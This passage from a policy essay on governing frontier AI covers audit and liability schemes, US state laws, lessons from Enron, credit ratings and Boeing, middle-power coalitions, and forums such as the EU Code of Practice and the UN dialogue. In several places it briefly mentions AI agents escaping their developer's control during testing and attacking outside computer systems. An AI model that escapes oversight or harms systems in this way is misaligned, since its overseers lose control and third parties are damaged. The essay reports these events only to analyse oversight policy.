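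In return, the developer would get protection from tort claims, which are lawsuits over injuries or damaged property, when a customer's misuse of its model caused the harm. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since a fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the criminal used a phone. The developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, so the victims of an escape like July's could still sue.

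The protection gives companies a reason to join, but it also weakens their other reasons to be careful. In the earlier example, a safety test saved the company $200 million in expected losses from an accident. If the accident involved a customer's misuse and the company had a certificate, most of that saving could disappear. The company would then run the test only if the private body required it, so the public would depend heavily on that body's standards. Ball suggests legislators could reduce this problem by removing or weakening the protection for the largest harms, such as those above $500 million.

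He also has a clever answer to the danger that developers will choose the most lenient inspector. If the government revokes a private body's licence, every developer it certified loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid an inspector with careless clients. But the threat becomes less believable as the inspector gets bigger, since a commission might hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits over one company's accident.

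### What state legislators accepted

California's SB 813 began much like Ball's proposal, but legislators removed most of the legal protection before it became law. The first version went further than his by protecting businesses that used a certified model, as well as its developer, from almost all claims except those for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that certifiers competing for business would have an incentive to lower their standards. It also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. Consumer lawyers, campaign groups and the state's Chamber of Commerce all opposed that version.

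In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to a weaker protection: courts would presume that a certified developer had taken due care unless someone proved otherwise. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 protects developers even less. An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Consumer lawyers had argued that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so developers gain little by volunteering for audits.

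Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association feared that California's standards would conflict with national and international ones.

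Other states have been more cautious. Virginia's legislature voted 84 to 14 and 40 to 0 for a study of independent verification, according to Fathom (2026). The study should lead to a licensing bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill containing a voluntary pilot programme, Fathom announced in May. A separate law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), requires a working group to evaluate the laws that create private verification organisations.

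| State | What legislators passed in 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Compulsory annual audits | Audit duty starts in January 2028 |
| California | Voluntary verification and a compulsory register of auditors | Criteria for verifiers due by January 2028, register by January 2029 |
| Virginia | A study of licensing private verifiers | Possible bill in early 2027 |
| Connecticut | A voluntary pilot and a working group | Working group reports by February 2027 |

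So far, legislators like independent inspection much more than they like giving legal immunity to companies that accept it. But without immunity, a voluntary scheme has to rely on customers, insurers or government buyers to make a certificate valuable.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron was paying Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen stood to lose a lot by upsetting its client. Andersen was also sometimes auditing arrangements it had helped design. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from its work for the company.

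Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, and within a year the firm had stopped auditing public companies. The Transparency Coalition cites Andersen's collapse as evidence that one fraud can destroy an auditor. It can, but fear of ruin didn't make Andersen strict enough in time. The partners who dealt with Enron gained every year they kept the client, while ruin was only a possibility.

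### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies are an even closer parallel to a regulatory market, because the US government formally recognised a few private firms and gave their ratings legal weight. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. Many investors could buy only securities with high ratings. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the most generous one.

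The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of those given that rating in 2006. The commission blamed causes including faulty computer models, pressure from the banks that paid for ratings, and the pursuit of market share.

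Honest mistakes about house prices explain some of these failures. But competition didn't correct them, since an agency that became stricter would have lost business to its rivals. AI inspectors could face the same pressure, and the products they judge would change faster than mortgages.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf.

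A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. For example, Boeing had not told the FAA that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and found the result catastrophic. The committee also cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did work for the FAA, in which 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure.

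The FAA had legal powers that no AI auditor has, including the power to ground aircraft, but it couldn't use them well without the right information. Delegation can still be sensible, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. But the regulator needs enough experts of its own to notice when those engineers leave something out.

### Would the repairs work for AI?

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can punish them. It also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor.

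In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, although they chose many of those audits because they were riskier. Auditors still do poor work, but the board is now catching them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, which would set standards subject to government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. California's law makes a modest start by having officials develop procedures for suspending verifiers that are incompetent or have conflicts of interest.

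The ban on consulting would be harder to copy, because the few people who are best at finding a model's weaknesses are often also the best at fixing them. A reasonable compromise would let auditors explain a flaw but not design a safeguard they will inspect the following year.

Sarbanes-Oxley left companies paying their own auditors, which would be a bigger problem in AI. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one, but an AI auditor with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its revenue if one left. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to have another source of money at level 3 and above. A government could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself, so that auditors wouldn't lose business by being strict.

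In 2010, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, to study a similar solution for credit ratings, in which a system would assign rating agencies to new securities. The SEC never set one up. Banks still choose and pay the agencies, though the SEC now examines each agency every year. Assigning auditors to about a dozen AI developers would be much simpler than assigning agencies to thousands of securities.

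After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and to review critical new design features more closely before delegating work on them. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, managers' opportunities to retaliate against these employees. An AI law should similarly protect an auditor's sources inside the company, and public testers should repeat some of the auditor's work.

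Financial auditing has another rule worth copying. Since 1995, a US accountant who finds a serious illegal act that managers won't correct has had to tell the company's board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC, and if it doesn't, the accountant must. The Illinois audit provisions contain no such duty. An auditor who discovered that a company was testing dangerous agents without monitors would report this to the company, and the attorney general might receive only a redacted copy of the report a month later.

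## Coalitions of middle powers

Most governments have no domestic frontier AI company to inspect, and few have a big enough market to let them impose conditions on a foreign one. Some have therefore started to act together. Their main joint statement so far is the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026.

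### The Call for Control

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed to join within ten minutes of hearing from Støre, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which draws on interviews in the Wall Street Journal. In the published text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

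The Call isn't binding, doesn't define the thresholds and doesn't create a testing regime (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The signatories ask companies for "mandatory" testing, but only a law can make testing mandatory, and few signatories outside the EU have such a law.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. The European countries were Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The others were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the major countries missing.

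Trump told the UN that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China didn't sign either, but it accepts international oversight within the UN. According to Reporter.gr, many analysts think a standard-setting body would achieve little without both governments.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the global agreement the signatories want would take years, while the EU and the United States could already use existing laws against the companies. That is a fair criticism of the European Commission, which has such powers, but it applies less well to Kenya or Singapore, which can't enforce European or American law.

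### What followed in Paris

France was not on the launch list but has worked closely with the group. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron held a video meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, which produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The call lists the September declaration among the efforts it builds on, but that doesn't make France a signatory of the declaration.

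Reports disagree about who signed in Paris. The Canadian prime minister's office named six countries, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Six is the safer count, because the Dutch list exactly matches the Arabic news site Arab48's list of countries whose leaders took part, and so may include some that attended without signing.

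Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Developers promised to build ways of shutting down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". This would cover a test like OpenAI's in July, which falls outside several laws. They made a weaker promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices, so a company could argue that it already does enough. The French presidency gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

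### Conditions on market access

The EU can make safety requirements a condition of selling AI in Europe. Smaller countries could do the same if they acted together. Suppose a company expects to lose $300 million a year, mostly through delays and leaks, if it opens its internal tests to foreign inspectors. A single country where it earns $50 million a year can't persuade it to accept inspections. But if ten such countries set the same condition, the company would lose $500 million a year by refusing, so it does better to let the inspectors in.

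But if four of the ten drop the condition, only $300 million is at stake and the company no longer has a reason to agree. Each country is tempted to be one of the four, because it would get the newest models without a dispute and still benefit from any inspections the others obtained. Members could reduce the temptation by bringing the condition into force only once enough of them have passed it into law. They could also make it easier for the company to agree by accepting one another's inspections, so that it faced one visit instead of ten.

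A coalition could also threaten to change suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that a bloc could move to open-weight models if Washington restricted access to the best American ones. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that American models' share of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, has already fallen from about 70 percent to nearly 30 percent in a year. But American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market.

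This threat is more useful for winning access than for improving safety. If a coalition moved its hospitals and banks to Chinese open-weight models, it would depend less on Washington, but it would be using models that nobody can recall, from developers over which it has even less influence.

### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

Several middle powers have suppliers that AI developers can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Germany's Zeiss makes the mirrors for those machines. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung produce most of the fast memory that AI chips use. These countries' governments could threaten to restrict supplies if Washington cut off their access to models or refused to share safety information.

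An embargo might take months or years to hurt because chips already in American data centres would keep running, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide within hours of Washington's order in June. The United States could also retaliate by blocking exports of the light sources for ASML's best machines, which ASML makes in San Diego.

Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. In 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals it sold to South Korea. Korean companies found other suppliers and made more of the chemicals at home, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. ASML's machines would be much harder to replace, but a serious threat to withhold them would give the United States a strong reason to pay for an alternative.

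### Contracts for data centres and models

A friendlier approach is to give AI companies something they need in return for guaranteed access to their AI. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that middle powers host secure data centres for frontier companies. This would also strengthen the companies' bargaining position with the US government. Forethought further suggests that middle powers buy shares in the companies, and that they use AI widely so that cutting a country off would cost the companies more.

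But a contract with a company doesn't bind that company's government. Anthropic had extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries less than two weeks before the June order, and no contract could have required Anthropic to break American law. A country that wanted a dependable guarantee of access would need one from the American government, perhaps in a trade agreement that requires a notice period before any cut-off.

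Hosting a data centre gives a country some physical control, because it can inspect the site or cut off the power. But the company could keep its newest models in its home country, and the host would take on new dangers. This year Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, according to Gupta's *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (2026).

Host governments could ask for oversight as well as access. They could require a site's operator to record every large training run there, let inspectors check the records, and report an escaped agent within a day. Those rules would cover only work done at the site, but they would apply during development, when OpenAI's agents escaped.

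### Building a frontier model together

Middle powers could reduce their dependence much further by building their own frontier model. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Reed (2026) in June that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. He expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion.

The estimate assumes a project with about 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Each chip would use roughly two kilowatts, including cooling, for a total of about 6 gigawatts, the output of six large nuclear reactors. Leicht's ideal coalition of Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea produces well over $30 trillion a year, so $125 billion a year would be less than half a percent of its output. By comparison, Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race* put this year's expected AI investment by American technology giants at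 about $650 billion.

The coalition could therefore afford it, but Leicht doubts that any treasury would agree to pay. The project has no clear customers, and US pressure or domestic opposition could stop it after governments have spent much of the money. Washington could impose tariffs or withhold intelligence on unrelated matters, such as the war in Ukraine.

The United States could also obstruct the work directly. Nvidia would probably welcome another large customer, but it would need the government's permission to export the chips. An administration that had just restricted Fable 5 because of its hacking ability would have little reason to help foreigners build an equivalent it couldn't control. The project would also need American coding agents at first, because frontier laboratories already use them for much of their work. Its members would have to use their control over chokepoints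 in the chip supply chain to get the chips and the agents, so a joint model is hardly an alternative to using that leverage. Leicht concludes that the project probably won't happen.

Supporters of pooling resources often cite Airbus, which European countries created because none of them could compete alone with American aircraft makers. Airbus shows that such cooperation can succeed, but it began in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* suggests a cheaper option, in which middle powers would jointly research other approaches to AI, such as systems for robots, instead of only copying the current one. This research could produce a breakthrough, but that is too unpredictable to base a safety policy on.

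A joint model would increase the coalition's independence more than it would improve oversight. Its engineers would learn how frontier systems work, and some could later become inspectors. But the project would add another competitor to the race, under pressure to justify $500 billion of public money. Leicht's plan would give top engineers enormous computing power and keep politicians out of their way, so the coalition would also need someone to oversee its own laboratory.

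### Four possible futures

The value of each kind of leverage depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which Carnegie published in October, sorts the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap ones.

In "Chokepoint World", Carnegie's case of fast progress and a large gap, a small group of companies builds systems that rivals can't easily copy. The US government then has the means and a motive to restrict access. Middle powers' best option may be a position in the supply chain, or some other mutual dependence, that makes it reluctant to cut them off. The table sets out what the two variables suggest for each case.

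| Case | Speed of progress | Gap between best and cheap models | What a middle power should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold something the United States needs |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate a good place in the queue, and use the time to build alternatives |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Adopt AI quickly and prepare for disruption, since rivals can get similar models |
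| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Choose cheap, suitable models and put them to good use |

Governments don't know which case they will face, so Winter-Levy and colleagues look for policies that work in several cases. They think chokepoints are useful in almost every case, and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. Where the right choice is unclear, governments should gather information, keep their options open and insure against the most dangerous outcomes, but not wait for certainty. Taiwan would be worse off today if it had waited before investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

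A coalition's access to the best models also depends on what those models are good for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a great power can keep its models to itself if AI mainly strengthens armed forces. But if AI mainly strengthens economies, a great power gains by spreading it at home and among its allies. A coalition is therefore more likely to keep access to a model that designs drugs than to one that breaks into computers.

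A government that cares about safety as well as access faces a trade-off whether the gap between the leading AI models and the rest is large or small. A large gap leaves only a few companies to oversee, but it puts them in the strongest bargaining position. A small gap lets a coalition reject an unsafe product and buy another, but it also means that dangerous abilities soon reach models anyone can download. Chinese models came close to the American leaders in July, which suggests that the gap in general ability is now small. It could still be large for hacking or for models that companies have not released.

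### Dependence on the great powers

Middle powers depend on the countries and companies they want to restrain. Gupta gives the example of Ukrainian sea drones that lost their connection in 2022 on the way to attack Russian ships. This happened because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service in the area, and Ukraine had no right to compel him. Gupta argues that middle powers can choose how dependent to be but can't become fully independent, since even a home-built system needs foreign chips, models and cloud services.

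Using more AI may make the problem worse. Forethought is right that losing a big customer hurts the supplier, but a break may hurt the customer more. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that middle powers will lose much of their diplomatic leverage if companies from the superpowers automate large parts of their economies. For example, a government that needed an American model to run its tax office would hesitate to fine the company that made it.

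Defenders of coalitions reply that dependence is a reason to cooperate. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no single middle power can match the United States or China, but argues that together they can preserve meaningful technological agency. The European Council on Foreign Relations considers a special relationship with one superpower a risky way to get access to AI, because the stronger partner can use the relationship to coerce the weaker one. It prefers a club that shares the cost of developing AI. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) also supports cooperation, because middle powers did better together than apart in earlier cyber crises.

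These replies are more convincing about bargaining than about self-sufficiency. Matan Chorev of RAND expects AI to frustrate emerging powers' hopes of strategic autonomy, because none of them has the full combination of chips, computing, money, talent and energy that frontier AI requires. But he also says in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* that the United States and China will still depend on others for resources and markets. A coalition can use that dependence to bargain even if it never builds a frontier model.

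### Access before rules

Many middle powers want the best models more urgently than they want rules for them. By late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the newest hacking tools, according to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. For a foreign bank trying to fix its software, the immediate safety problem was getting the same tools. At a Carnegie event that month, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute said countries had to negotiate access to US technology, as Broadband Breakfast's *Europe’s ‘Middle Powers’ Face Structural Challenges in AI Race* (2026) reported.

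This gives Washington an easy way to divide a coalition. It could offer early access to countries that drop their demands for inspection, and any government that refused would have to explain why to its own banks and hospitals. Chatham House acknowledges that siding with a superpower can be the most rational choice for a state with acute security threats or little technical capacity. But that state may have to adopt its partner's standards, and it can do little if the partner changes course.

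Middle powers also disagree about what they want. Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers* doubts that such a varied group could have common interests. Singapore's foreign minister wants the UN to consider a framework convention on AI, while Carney has proposed a body for "technological stability". After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states might take different approaches to monitoring models. The signatories of the September Call include democracies and monarchies, which would probably disagree about whether AI oversight should cover surveillance or political speech.

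Middle powers can form a coalition without agreeing on everything. Governments that disagree about censorship can still want a warning when an escaped AI agent attacks a hospital. A coalition with narrower demands can keep more members, and the US government will find it harder to portray those demands as an attack on American companies.

### Companies at the table

Carney said of middle powers in January, "If we're not at the table, we're on the menu." A sceptic could answer that AI companies already have the seats these states want. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both addressed the UN in September, and Amodei proposed an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Both joined the Paris meeting, as did Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Arab48 reported that the participant list included no official EU representative, although the EU has legal powers over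 the companies.

It makes sense to include the companies because they know how their models behave and can shut them down, whereas most of the governments can do neither. An agreement they helped write is also more likely to be practical. But a company can't bind its competitors, and Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call. A coalition of governments could apply the same conditions to every developer, if its members were willing to lose access to models that didn't meet them.

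### Sharing warnings

Members could begin by sharing incident reports, which the September signatories have requested and which doesn't need Washington's consent. Germany and Australia both signed the Call, and OpenAI's agents have affected computer systems in both countries. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable secrecy agreements. Under such an agreement, the Commission could warn Australia about a dangerous agent, and Australia could share its own investigators' findings.

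Members could also divide up model testing. Britain and Japan already have government testing institutes. The participants in Paris agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a shared public repository. A country with no testers of its own could then use the results to decide whether to buy a model. For the warnings to be equally useful, the Commission would have to be less secretive than it was about OpenAI's report on the German wiki.

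## Multistakeholder forums

At the Paris meeting in November, companies joined a discussion that governments had convened. Multistakeholder forums routinely bring companies and governments together, along with civil society groups such as charities and campaigners. How well these forums work depends on who can take part, who writes the text, how the group establishes agreement, and why anyone complies. Advocates usually cite the internet, which has run partly on rules made this way for decades.

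### How the internet's rule-makers work

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers exchange data. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list for free. People take part as individuals, although employers pay for many of them to be there. The group's chair declares "rough consensus" without a vote once the group has dealt with every serious objection, even if some people still disagree. A steering group then reviews the text, and anyone who thinks the process went wrong can appeal.

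This makes it hard to win through numbers or money alone. In 2016 a banking industry group asked the IETF to keep an older method of exchanging keys in TLS 1.3, the new version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, because banks relied on it to monitor their own networks. The working group left the method out because it thought the method made everyone's traffic less secure.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian nonprofit, coordinates the domain name system. Companies that sell names, other businesses and non-commercial users work out policies together, and ICANN's board approves them. Governments advise the board, which needs a 60 percent vote to reject advice they all support. Unlike the IETF, ICANN can enforce its rules. A company needs a contract with ICANN to sell names in domains such as .com, and ICANN can end the contract if the company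 breaks the rules.

### Why networks follow the rules

The IETF can't punish anyone for ignoring its standards, but companies adopt the main ones out of self-interest. A network that used its own addressing system couldn't exchange data with the rest of the internet, and its customers would leave. Each new user of a standard also makes it more valuable to the others.

The IETF has done much worse when a rule mostly benefits people other than those who follow it. In May 2000 it recommended that networks block outgoing data with a forged return address, which attackers use to flood victims with traffic. Blocking this data takes some effort and mostly protects other networks. More than twenty years later, many networks still let it through.

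Frontier AI safety is more like the problem of forged addresses than like ordinary internet standards, because a company that skips a safety test still has a product that works. A forum's recommendation wouldn't change the costs that led the company in the earlier worked example to skip its test.

Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, points out that US government agencies and publicly funded universities designed the internet's basic protocols before many private firms became involved. Private laboratories, by contrast, built the leading AI models with their own money, and industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024. Most people at an AI forum can't examine the models they are discussing, whereas engineers at an IETF meeting can read and test the protocol.

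Developers might still follow a few AI standards without being legally required to. In July the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, started a group on verifying the identity of AI agents. If websites turned away agents without recognised identification, developers would have a commercial reason to provide it. Such a standard might also help a victim like Hugging Face find out whose agents were attacking it, though an agent that has escaped its developer's control might hide its identity.

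### Drafting the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice came out of the most ambitious multistakeholder process for frontier AI so far. The AI Office invited applications in July 2024 and opened the process that September with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) cites a Commission figure of nearly 1,400 for the first drafting round. Participants included AI companies, businesses that use their models, authors and publishers, academics and campaign groups.

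Participants advised on the Code but didn't write it or vote on it. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and draft the text. Participants could comment on each draft in online meetings or in writing, and the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft alone. The AI Office and a board of EU member states then judged whether the final version was adequate. Because participants had no veto, the chairs didn't have to weaken the text to get everyone to accept it.

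The versions differed most over which dangers a company had to assess and how it should respect copyright.

| Version | Dangers to assess | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Six systemic risks | Checks on the copyright status of other people's datasets |
| Second, December 2024 | Systemic risks, plus an optional tier that included fundamental rights | Copyright checks remain |
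| Third, March 2025 | Large-scale illegal discrimination moves to the optional tier | Copyright checks become "reasonable efforts" to obtain information |
| Final, July 2025 | Four named risks and a duty to look for others | Whistleblower protection removed, outside evaluation kept |

The four risks named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. That was still quick compared with the private standards bodies working on other parts of the AI Act, which expected to need up to three years (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*).

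### How much the companies influenced the Code

AI companies had more access than anyone else to the chairs drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission held separate workshops for them, arguing that they were the main businesses the Code would cover. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, found that 15 US companies made up nearly half of those invited. Other participants couldn't unmute themselves in meetings, so they submitted questions through an online tool and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. Sources told the investigators that participants never received minutes of the company workshops, despite a promise to share them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.

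Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to take part. The claim of equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of workshops for one group. But the companies knew things the chairs needed to learn, and the AI Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society at all.

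Campaign groups with formal access could still struggle to take part. They often had one or two people to follow the whole process, and they received long technical drafts at short notice. One participant from a nonprofit told the investigators that the big technology firms had more policy staff than all the civil society groups combined. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reported that even supporters of the process thought its speed and the technical knowledge required kept people out.

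The best evidence of company influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in lobbying papers to ask for large-scale illegal discrimination to be made an optional risk, and the third draft of the Code made it one. Members of the European Parliament called the drafts' narrowing of the law "dangerous, undemocratic", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The final Code removed the optional category but didn't include discrimination in its list of named risks.

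The companies also lost some arguments. They had resisted outside evaluation, but the final Code generally requires it for new models with systemic risk, unless they are similarly safe to models that already comply. The four named risks also include the dangers that most concern people who work on frontier AI safety. The lobbying seems to have weakened protection for authors and victims of discrimination more than it weakened the rules on catastrophic risk.

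The safety rules are weaker for unreleased models, like those behind the July break-in. In 2025, Torchio and Goodgeri criticised the Code for lacking measures to reduce risks during development, and for requiring full reports to the AI Office only when a company releases a model. They wanted companies to send interim reports before release.

Companies had leverage partly because signing the Code was voluntary. Some EU officials measured success by the number of big signatories, so a company could demand changes by threatening not to sign. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest text. They argued that the Commission, where Nemitz had been a director, had more leverage than it was using, because it could give the Code general validity across the EU without any company's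 signature.

The Code set a standard, the first oversight task, and did so better than the voluntary frameworks companies write alone. Companies take it seriously because the AI Act backs it.

The next set of EU rules may be written less openly. Private European standards bodies are writing technical standards that will eventually supplement the Code, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that technology companies dominated the bodies' work on AI. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make these bodies' development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

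### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Since 2023, governments have also met AI companies and researchers at a series of summits. The host country chooses the guests and the subject, and diplomats negotiate a nonbinding declaration that governments can sign or refuse. Companies sometimes make separate promises.

| Summit | Main results | Oversight task it helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, Britain, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU recognised the risk of catastrophic harm and backed an international scientific report | Getting information |
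| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks | Setting a standard, though each company chose its own |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries backed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Little direct help |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries backed a voluntary declaration, and companies promised to share data on how people use AI | Getting information, mostly about AI's economic effects |

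The Bletchley summit was the most useful for oversight. The United States and China both signed its declaration, and Britain launched the testing institute now called the AI Security Institute. The scientific report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gave governments a common account of what AI models could do and where experts disagreed.

Later summits focused less on dangerous models. The first summit was called a safety summit, the Paris meeting an action summit and the New Delhi meeting an impact summit. The United States and Britain refused to sign even the mild Paris text, and Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, which concentrated on spreading AI's benefits and left safety measures voluntary.

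A host that wants every important government to sign has to remove whatever any of them strongly opposes. The summits also changed because many poorer countries cared more about getting AI than about restraining it, and they were right to want their priorities discussed. But the more than 80 governments at a later meeting ended up asking less of frontier developers than the governments in Seoul had.

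The Seoul commitments were the most specific promises from the summits. Companies agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and explain how they would stay below it. Most of the original signatories later published frameworks, though these scored poorly in the review by Stelling and colleagues. No summit had the power to inspect a company or make it improve.

### The UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel

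In August 2025, the UN General Assembly tried to establish a permanent forum for this work by creating an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026).

Two diplomats, from El Salvador and Estonia, chaired the meeting, where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners could all speak. Organisations and individuals had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the participants called for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of AI governance. Hardly anyone could oppose that goal, and the participants didn't negotiate binding rules to enforce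 it.

The submissions show why a firmer agreement was difficult. Only governments ranked building countries' AI skills and capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments also disagreed with each other about human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, but the joint statement from China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! found that the statements contained very little on where countries could work together to stop AI from threatening peace and security. The most promising common ground was access to the technology.

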